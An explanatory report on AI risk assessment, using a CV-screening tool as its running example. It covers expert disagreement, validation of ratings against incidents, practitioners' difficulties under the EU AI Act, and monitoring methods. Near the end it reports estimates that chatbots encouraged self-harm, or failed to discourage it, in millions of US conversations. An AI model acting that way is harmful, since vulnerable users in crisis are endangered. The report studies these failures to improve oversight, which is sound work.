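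Even engineers with the same facts and numerical methods can reach very different estimates of risk. In the ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001), seven European teams analysed the risks of one ammonia storage plant. They received the same documents, visited the site together and agreed on common assumptions. In *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report large differences in the teams' estimates of both how often accidents would happen and how bad they would be.

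The teams that estimated probabilities largely agreed on which accident scenarios posed the most risk. Teams that ranked scenarios without probabilities could reach completely different conclusions. The differences came partly from choices the instructions left open, such as which failure database to use and where to draw the boundary of the analysis. A ranking may therefore be more reliable than the numbers behind it, but only when assessors use the same kind of method.

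Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams' best estimates. The same could happen with the CV tool. An assessor who reports a range of 2,250 to 2,355 wrongful rejections has allowed for uncertainty in the recruiters' catch rate, but not for the chance that another assessor would define "qualified" differently.

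### Estimates from 272 experts

The largest recent survey of this kind covered AI in general, where experts have much less evidence than the ammonia teams had. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

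The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as usual, and once assuming practical, cost-effective safeguards. They also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for addressing it.

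Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The interval reflects the precision of the average and is not a direct measure of how far the experts agreed. If all 120 experts who claimed expertise in this risk answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, so many experts gave probabilities far below 21.5% and others gave much higher ones.

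Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts diverged most over the probability of catastrophe. Part of the disagreement may come from ambiguity in the questions. The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, so one expert might have been thinking of deaths and another of the collapse of democracy. The researchers also deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" safeguards short, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

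The experts agreed more about who is vulnerable. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and most fell on the median. By this test, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". This result is stronger than it looks because the test is harder to pass at the top of the five-point scale, where only two options are within one point of the median, than in the middle, where three are.

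The study reports no comparison of the spread of estimates between rounds, so it doesn't show whether feedback narrowed them. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because the survey filled in each expert's earlier answers to save time. Experts who left an answer unchanged may have still believed it, or they may have been in a hurry.

Discussion doesn't guarantee agreement. In a 2022 tournament, experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions, debated threats such as AI and nuclear war. The organisers hoped that months of discussion would produce shared estimates, but the two groups did not converge, according to *The Extinction Tournament*. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version of the Delphi method that doesn't require consensus. This is sensible because pressure to agree can make a group look more certain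 without giving it new evidence.

### Error or different values?

Better evidence and more raters should reduce disagreement that comes from carelessness or missing facts. When raters disagree because they hold different values, the average of many raters will be stable but will depend on whom the company invited. In their own results, Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about who is vulnerable as largely factual, and disagreement about who is responsible as largely about values.

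The psychiatrists' ratings differed in a consistent direction, which random error would not produce. Over all eight scales, the most lenient psychiatrist gave a higher rating than the strictest one in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. The gap was largest on the scale for whether a chatbot made its limits clear. The strictest psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this scale, including 96% of those that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4.

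In interviews afterwards, the strictest psychiatrist said that a response earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The most lenient required only that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both standards are defensible, so Jafari and colleagues object to averaging the scores, which would turn a 4 and a 2 into a 3 that neither psychiatrist agrees with. They also doubt that more training would help, because for the two to agree, one would have to give up a considered view of good care.

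This is good evidence of a difference in values on that one scale, but the evidence is weaker for the harm ratings. The paper states that 5 was the best score on every scale, but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm. The strictest psychiatrist's harm ratings averaged above 4.7, which could mean that psychiatrist thought the responses were very dangerous or very safe. Ratings so close to the end of the scale also vary little, which may have lowered the coefficients. The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so nobody knows how closely each psychiatrist's second ratings would have matched the first.

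Assessors can also differ consistently without having different values. One of the four raters in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* gave higher scores for recognition than the others, but may have read the scale differently. Huang and colleagues' two assessors disagreed 12 times, with one giving the higher score in seven cases and the other in five. They might show no strong pattern like this if they were interpreting unclear evidence.

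Assessors can often separate facts from values by splitting the question. Two psychiatrists should be able to agree on whether a chatbot told the user that it was an AI, while the provider can openly set and defend a rule on whether it must. For the CV tool, assessors could agree that a wrongly rejected applicant spends three more months looking for work, but disagree about how serious that is. The company should record that disagreement, because averaging the severity scores would hide it from whoever decides whether the risk is acceptable.

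### Do ratings predict harm?

No published study appears to have compared the ratings in AI risk assessments with the harm the same systems later caused. Researchers have compared developers' lists of risks with incident databases and tested whether software recognises risks from past incidents, but neither kind of study checks a system's rating against what later happened.

The closest test in AI concerns forecasts of progress. In the 2022 tournament, 169 people predicted events that included AI's scores on standard tests, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. On MATH, a maths test, experts had given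 the actual result a probability of 21.4%, and superforecasters 9.3%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the figures were 25% and 7.2%. These were forecasts of ability, which is only one part of a risk estimate, but an assessor who underestimates what a model can do may also underestimate the harm it can cause.

In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) studied two teams in an English hospital trust. The teams listed what could go wrong with two antibiotics and scored each failure for probability and severity. The researchers compared the lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had foreseen the type of incident in 13 cases. Seven of the nine they missed involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem.

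The teams' probability scores had little relation to how often staff reported each failure. The teams expected most failures to happen at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams also gave much higher severity scores than the staff did. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since the staff were reporting actual incidents and the teams had to imagine theirs.

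This evidence against the ratings has three limitations. Hospital staff don't report every mistake, so the teams may have been right about the frequency. With only 13 incidents to compare, the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The incidents also happened before the teams met in 2009, so the study didn't test whether the teams' scores predicted future incidents. The omitted doses are harder to explain away because they were already in the hospitals' own records.

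Similarly, a British radiotherapy centre's risk assessment failed to anticipate 13 of 38 incidents, according to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*. The two studies suggest that experienced staff may miss a third or more of the types of incident that occur, even in a process they carry out every day. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes correcting such assessments by linking incident reports to the database that holds the original ratings.

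There is little evidence from other industries either. In *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers found that industries use numerical risk analysis widely but that academics have done much less research on whether it is valid. In the nuclear industry, Lois, of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and other researchers set up a study to compare predictions of human error with what operators did in simulators, which let researchers observe responses to emergencies that almost never happen in real plants.

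Estimates of rare harms are difficult to check except by comparing assessors' answers. Suppose one expert gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance by 2030 and another gives it 21.5%. The first is giving a 95% chance that no catastrophe occurs and the second 78.5%, so if none occurs, the result would only slightly favour the first. Safeguards make checking even harder, because a correct warning that leads people to prevent a harm will look like a false alarm.

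Predictions about common harms are much easier to check. The CV company predicts that the employer will wrongly reject 36% of qualified applicants after the recruiters' review. A year later, auditors could examine another 1,800 applications, of which about 640 should come from qualified people. Their estimate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, small enough to show that the prediction was wrong if the true rate were 45%. The auditors would need to decide who was qualified without seeing the tool's scores or the first auditors' judgements. Otherwise, they might repeat the same errors and mistake agreement for accuracy.

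## What do practitioners find hard, and what helps?

The CV company may struggle to find even one experienced assessor. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), draws on interviews with 38 people in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Twenty-six worked for providers, deployers or organisations that were both, and the other 12 were experts. They discussed systems such as those that rank job applicants, check asylum seekers' dialects or predict prisoners' behaviour. None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risk.

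Two other studies cover practitioners in neighbouring fields. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) consulted 42 AI risk professionals and surveyed 44, of whom 29 had also been consulted.

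All three studies relied on small groups of people describing their own work. FRA's interviewees had not yet had to comply with the AI Act's main duties for hiring tools, because the interviews finished in early 2025 and those duties are still a year away.

Wairimu and colleagues counted how many of their participants raised each difficulty with privacy and data protection impact assessments:

| Difficulty | Participants who raised it (of 26) |
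|---|---|
| Organisational and cultural problems | 23 |
| Coordinating the people involved | 14 |
| Assessing and reducing risks | 13 |
| Colleagues see the assessment as a burden | 9 |
| Weak enforcement by authorities | 7 |
| No formal method or guidance | 7 |
| Gaps in knowledge | 5 |
| The time it takes | 5 |
| The assessment is a formality | 4 |
| Deciding what to include | 4 |
| Complex data processing | 4 |
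| Starting too late | 3 |
| Not updating the assessment | 2 |

These counts can understate how many participants saw a problem. Only two listed the failure to update assessments as a difficulty, but six said elsewhere in their interviews that organisations don't review assessments after finishing them. The largest category combines several causes, including tight budgets, poor knowledge of privacy, and a focus on risks to the organisation rather than to the people whose data it uses.

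### Unfamiliar rights

FRA's interviewees usually thought of privacy and data protection, and more of them considered discrimination than in its 2020 study, but they rarely considered other rights. Nobody from a provider or deployer in education mentioned the right to education, nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, and nobody in hiring mentioned the right to work and to choose an occupation.

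This omission could matter for the CV tool. If the tool rejected 40% of qualified applicants in every group, it would pass a test for unequal treatment, but 2,560 qualified people a year would still lose the chance of a job. An assessor who considered only discrimination might not count them.

Assessors can also lack technical knowledge. One privacy professional described assessments by lawyers who couldn't discuss how the system worked. FRA cites a Dutch trial in which some public bodies lacked the expertise to carry out a government method for assessing algorithms.

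Interviewees also disagreed about whether the law required an assessment. People describing the same system sometimes classified it differently. One thought a system wasn't high-risk because it didn't process personal data, and another because safeguards had ruled out every risk. Neither reason appears in the Act's classification rules. Several relied on the fact that a person made the final decision, although one interviewee in public benefits admitted that this person might just press the button and accept the AI's suggestion.

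Misclassifying an AI system can do more damage than a mistake in a later step, because the provider may skip the Article 9 assessment altogether. The Commission has drafted guidelines that may settle some disputes over classification.

### No figures for likelihood

Many of FRA's interviewees worked on new technology with few precedents. Others had no way to learn from their own systems' results. One deployer used AI to find security-related information in asylum hearings and sent the results to the security authorities, which never reported back, so the deployer couldn't count false alarms. In hiring, CVs often don't state ethnicity, so a provider that wanted to test for ethnic bias used applicants' nationality instead. The provider admitted that nationality was a poor substitute but had nothing better.

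The professionals whom Mengesha and colleagues consulted relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches to learn about incidents outside their own organisations. News coverage is skewed towards sudden, dramatic harms in English-speaking countries. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but it doesn't require those authorities to combine or publish the reports.

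Even a complete count of incidents wouldn't give a probability, because an assessor also needs to know how much people used the system. US regulators recorded 537 crashes involving self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance these vehicles drove rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million over the same period. So although crashes nearly doubled, the rate fell from about nine per million miles to about five. The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate based partly on one company's announcements. The researchers found too little data to estimate a trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms.

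The CV company could make the same mistake with complaints. If complaints doubled, the tool might have got worse, or twice as many people might have applied.

### Systems that deployers can't see inside

An employer that buys the CV tool depends on the company for information, and if the company builds on another developer's language model, it depends on that developer. Punzi and colleagues describe how missing information at one stage causes problems at the next. The model's developer may keep details secret for commercial reasons, and even a model that anyone can download may be too complex to explain. The CV company then can't collect all the evidence it needs, recruiters can't supervise the tool properly, and applicants can't get a clear explanation.

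Privacy professionals have dealt with suppliers for longer. Nine participants in the study by Wairimu and colleagues said suppliers carried out their own assessments. Some large suppliers share versions that save customers a lot of work. Other suppliers' documents were too thin to use, and one participant thought suppliers often made them vague on purpose.

A deployer may also lack the power to fix a risk it finds. One participant pointed out that a deployer may have to assess a system whose provider is much more powerful. A Dutch adviser's partial answer is to carry out a single "umbrella" assessment of a cloud service for many organisations and negotiate changes with the supplier on their behalf. Employers that use the CV tool could do the same, since fifty employers together might get test results that a small employer is unlikely to get on its own.

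### Late guidance and little time

FRA's interviewees asked for practical help, such as a template or checklist. One from public benefits complained of "drowning in all the well-meaning guidelines". There are plenty of general principles, but a deployer who has to fill in a form needs to know what counts as enough.

Official standards and templates are late, and publishing them may not solve the problem quickly. When Wairimu and colleagues held their interviews in early 2025, data protection impact assessments had been compulsory in the EU for almost seven years, yet 14 of the 26 participants still used methods that they or their organisations had devised. The European Data Protection Board introduced a common template only in 2026.

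Time is short partly because few people share the work. One consultant estimated that in 99% of cases a single person handles data protection. Several participants expected the AI Act to make this worse, and one described "assessment fatigue". Organisations could merge their privacy, security and human rights assessments, but of the 23 participants who discussed this, 13 saw difficulties and eight saw benefits. One difficulty is that few people understand all three subjects. One participant warned that making a data protection assessment part of a general business review would reduce it to one or two performance indicators.

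### Reasons to find low risk

A high risk rating means more work and often a later launch. Wairimu and colleagues report that organisations can avoid one at the screening stage, where many use a short questionnaire to decide whether they need a full data protection assessment. If the questionnaire asks only whether a project uses personal data, a busy manager can wrongly answer no and skip the assessment. One participant recommended asking about specific items, such as names or fingerprints, which are harder to overlook.

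Customers and authorities don't always push organisations to address risks. A provider told FRA that customers had shown too little interest in fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines. One employer had measured its hiring system's bias by sex and age, which raised awareness but led to no new policy. Seven of the 26 privacy professionals complained of weak enforcement, and several of them said authorities did not follow up on assessments.

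The interviews don't show how often people choose a low rating deliberately. Someone who has never heard of a right may fill in the form the same way as someone who would rather not think about it. Training would help the first person, but the second is more likely to respond to an inspector.

### Remedies that changed what people found

A remedy works if assessors find real risks they would otherwise have missed, or if an organisation makes a better decision and prevents harm. These outcomes are much harder to measure than whether people like a tool.

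Some of the clearest evidence on what helps is for outside review. When the New York state comptroller's office re-examined companies that the city's department had already checked under the city's hiring law, it found many more possible violations. The department was also independent of the companies, so independence alone wasn't enough. The comptroller's office was checking compliance with the law, which is easier than checking a risk estimate, and the result doesn't show that applicants were treated more fairly afterwards.

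An audit can miss a bias it wasn't designed to test for. The deployer of a system that predicts prisoners' behaviour told FRA that two audits had found no bias related to the variables the system used. An expert on the same system said it appeared to give Roma prisoners higher risk levels. Both statements could be true if ethnicity wasn't among those variables. The CV company should therefore let an outside reviewer choose some of the tests.

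Past incidents can also prompt assessors to think of more risks. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that draws on 2,034 recorded incidents. A user describes a product, and the system ranks the incidents by relevance, based on similar wording and shared features such as the technology, field and intended users. It then explains how each failure might happen in the new product and suggests safeguards.

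A language model compared the lists of incidents recommended by RiskLens with those from a simpler method and preferred RiskLens in 86.2% of cases. The researchers then added 13 features that users had asked for, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, and the figure rose to 91.4%. But they had also changed the judging criteria to reflect the same feedback, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Both figures measure a language model's preferences, not whether anyone assessed a risk more accurately.

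The accompanying study of 21 people familiar with AI is more relevant. Their diagrams and spoken accounts suggested that they considered a broader range of risks, used incidents to justify their judgements, and worked more systematically. This is stronger evidence that RiskLens changed how they approached the task than that it improved their results, because a longer list of risks can include more irrelevant ones.

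Hospital records offer some indirect support. The English hospital teams that overlooked omitted doses of antibiotics could have found seven reports of such omissions in their hospitals' own records. But prompts from news reports won't help with harms that nobody reports, such as the rejection of a qualified applicant who never learns why.

Prompts from news reports won't help with harms that nobody reports, such as when a qualified applicant is rejected and never learns why.

 

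Detailed rubrics seem to make ratings more consistent. In the rater experiments, people who answered set questions about security threats agreed far more often than psychiatrists who used broad scales. But the two groups had different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rubric.

### Remedies that people ask for

Guiding questions are popular. Interviewees in asylum, education, employment and public benefits told FRA that they needed guidance on assessing fundamental rights, although those in law enforcement disagreed about whether such an assessment was necessary. The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues turns Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and the Act's list of technical documents into questions for companies that make hiring tools. The researchers haven't yet tested whether companies that answer the questions find more risks.

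One researcher told Wairimu and colleagues that a good privacy template can ensure that people enter all the required information, but not that the information is correct. Three participants praised the detail of the French data protection authority's widely used method, but one found it overcomplicated and another considered it box-ticking. The Commission's draft template for rights assessments could have the same strengths and weaknesses.

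Professionals are less enthusiastic about involving the people affected. Of the 21 who discussed it, 11 said that organisations rarely or never did this, and five said that organisations did. They mentioned cost, confidentiality and clients who saw no reason to ask. Six consulted employee councils. These councils are suitable for software that monitors staff, but they represent people who already have jobs, so consulting them is a poor substitute for consulting applicants rejected by the CV tool.

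FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public, and their comments suggest what organisations miss. Parents worried that software for testing children's reading might misunderstand dialects or a stutter. Someone in Spain asked how people could complain about a police system they didn't know existed. Designers can test the reading software on more voices and notify people about the police system. But FRA didn't test whether using the comments improved an assessment.

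The professionals also disagree about publishing risk assessments. Of the 21 who discussed it, ten said that organisations kept their assessments private, and five said that organisations published them. Supporters expected publication to increase public trust, while one opponent feared that too much detail would help attackers. Wairimu and colleagues recorded these opinions but did not test whether publication has these effects. For the CV tool, publishing error rates and acceptability criteria would let outsiders challenge them without revealing how to break into the software. Publication could also tempt the company to leave out embarrassing findings, so an outside reviewer should see the full version.

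### Monitoring that reopens the assessment

Privacy professionals recommended or used review intervals ranging from three months to three years. Nine also described events that should trigger a review, such as a new supplier. One consultant advised clients to return to their assessments every four or five months, but found that most considered the job finished and forgot about it.

A trigger based on measured harm would be harder to forget. Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For the CV tool, the question could be "Among qualified applicants whose CVs the tool scores, how many does the employer wrongly reject each year?" The analyst then estimates the harm and the amount of exposure separately, and compares both with the previous period.

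The researchers' example of chatbots and self-harm shows why both the share and the number of bad responses matter. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million but fell from 60% to about a third of the total. A company that watched only the share would see an improvement and might not reopen its assessment, even though more people were at risk.

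These estimates are very uncertain because they apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. The researchers calculated only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

Classifying incidents also takes judgement. When people decided whether reports matched a precise question, their average agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving vehicles and 0.68 for harm involving chatbots. A language model agreed with them slightly better than they agreed with one another, at 0.69 and 0.81 respectively. Because each topic had only three or four human raters, Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a basic check on the software, not as proof that it can replace people.

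Of the 44 people surveyed, 42 said they would use the method's results if they could trust them, and 35 said they would have time to apply it themselves, at one to two hours per question. These answers show strong interest, but the study didn't follow any organisation to see whether monitoring led it to change an assessment or prevent a harm.

The CV company could test this cheaply by having auditors check a sample of applications every six months. It could commit in advance to reopening the assessment if the tool wrongly rejects more than 40% of qualified applicants, or more than 3,000 a year. It could later check how often crossing either threshold led to a change in the tool.

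### Do assessments become paperwork?

Critics fear that organisations will fill in the forms and carry on as before. Data protection has the longest record for testing this, and much of what Wairimu and colleagues heard supports the critics. Half of the 24 participants who described their approach had used or seen a lightweight version of the assessment, which some compared to box-ticking. Five said assessments were often an afterthought, done when changes were harder to make. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit criteria for deciding whether an assessment was good enough. One consultant said organisations put the finished document aside and forgot it.

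Other participants described assessments that affected decisions. One blocks an activity if its risks are too high. Another requires senior leaders to formally accept any serious risks that the organisation can't reduce in time. Eight said assessments showed managers what was happening inside their organisations, and nine said assessments helped identify and reduce risks to the people concerned. An employer told FRA that many "cowboy" companies did whatever they liked with personal data before the EU's data protection law. The employer expected the AI Act to weed out bad AI suppliers in the same way.

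Neither side has strong evidence about the average effect of privacy assessments. Professional privacy assessors have reasons to believe that their work is useful, but they also know its failings well. The interviews don't compare assessed projects with similar projects that had no assessment. An earlier review, cited by Wairimu and colleagues, found that studies of privacy assessments often contradicted one another.

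The critics are probably right about assessments that start after the important decisions have been made, or that nobody has the authority to act on. These are reasons to start assessments earlier and give assessors more power, not to abolish them. Without an assessment, the CV-screening company would have even less reason to count the qualified people its tool rejects.

A company can check whether its risk assessments are just paperwork by recording every decision they change, such as dropping a feature, adding a test or delaying a release. If several assessments in a row change nothing, the products may already have been safe, or the assessors may have missed something. An outside reviewer could find out which by repeating one of the assessments from the beginning.
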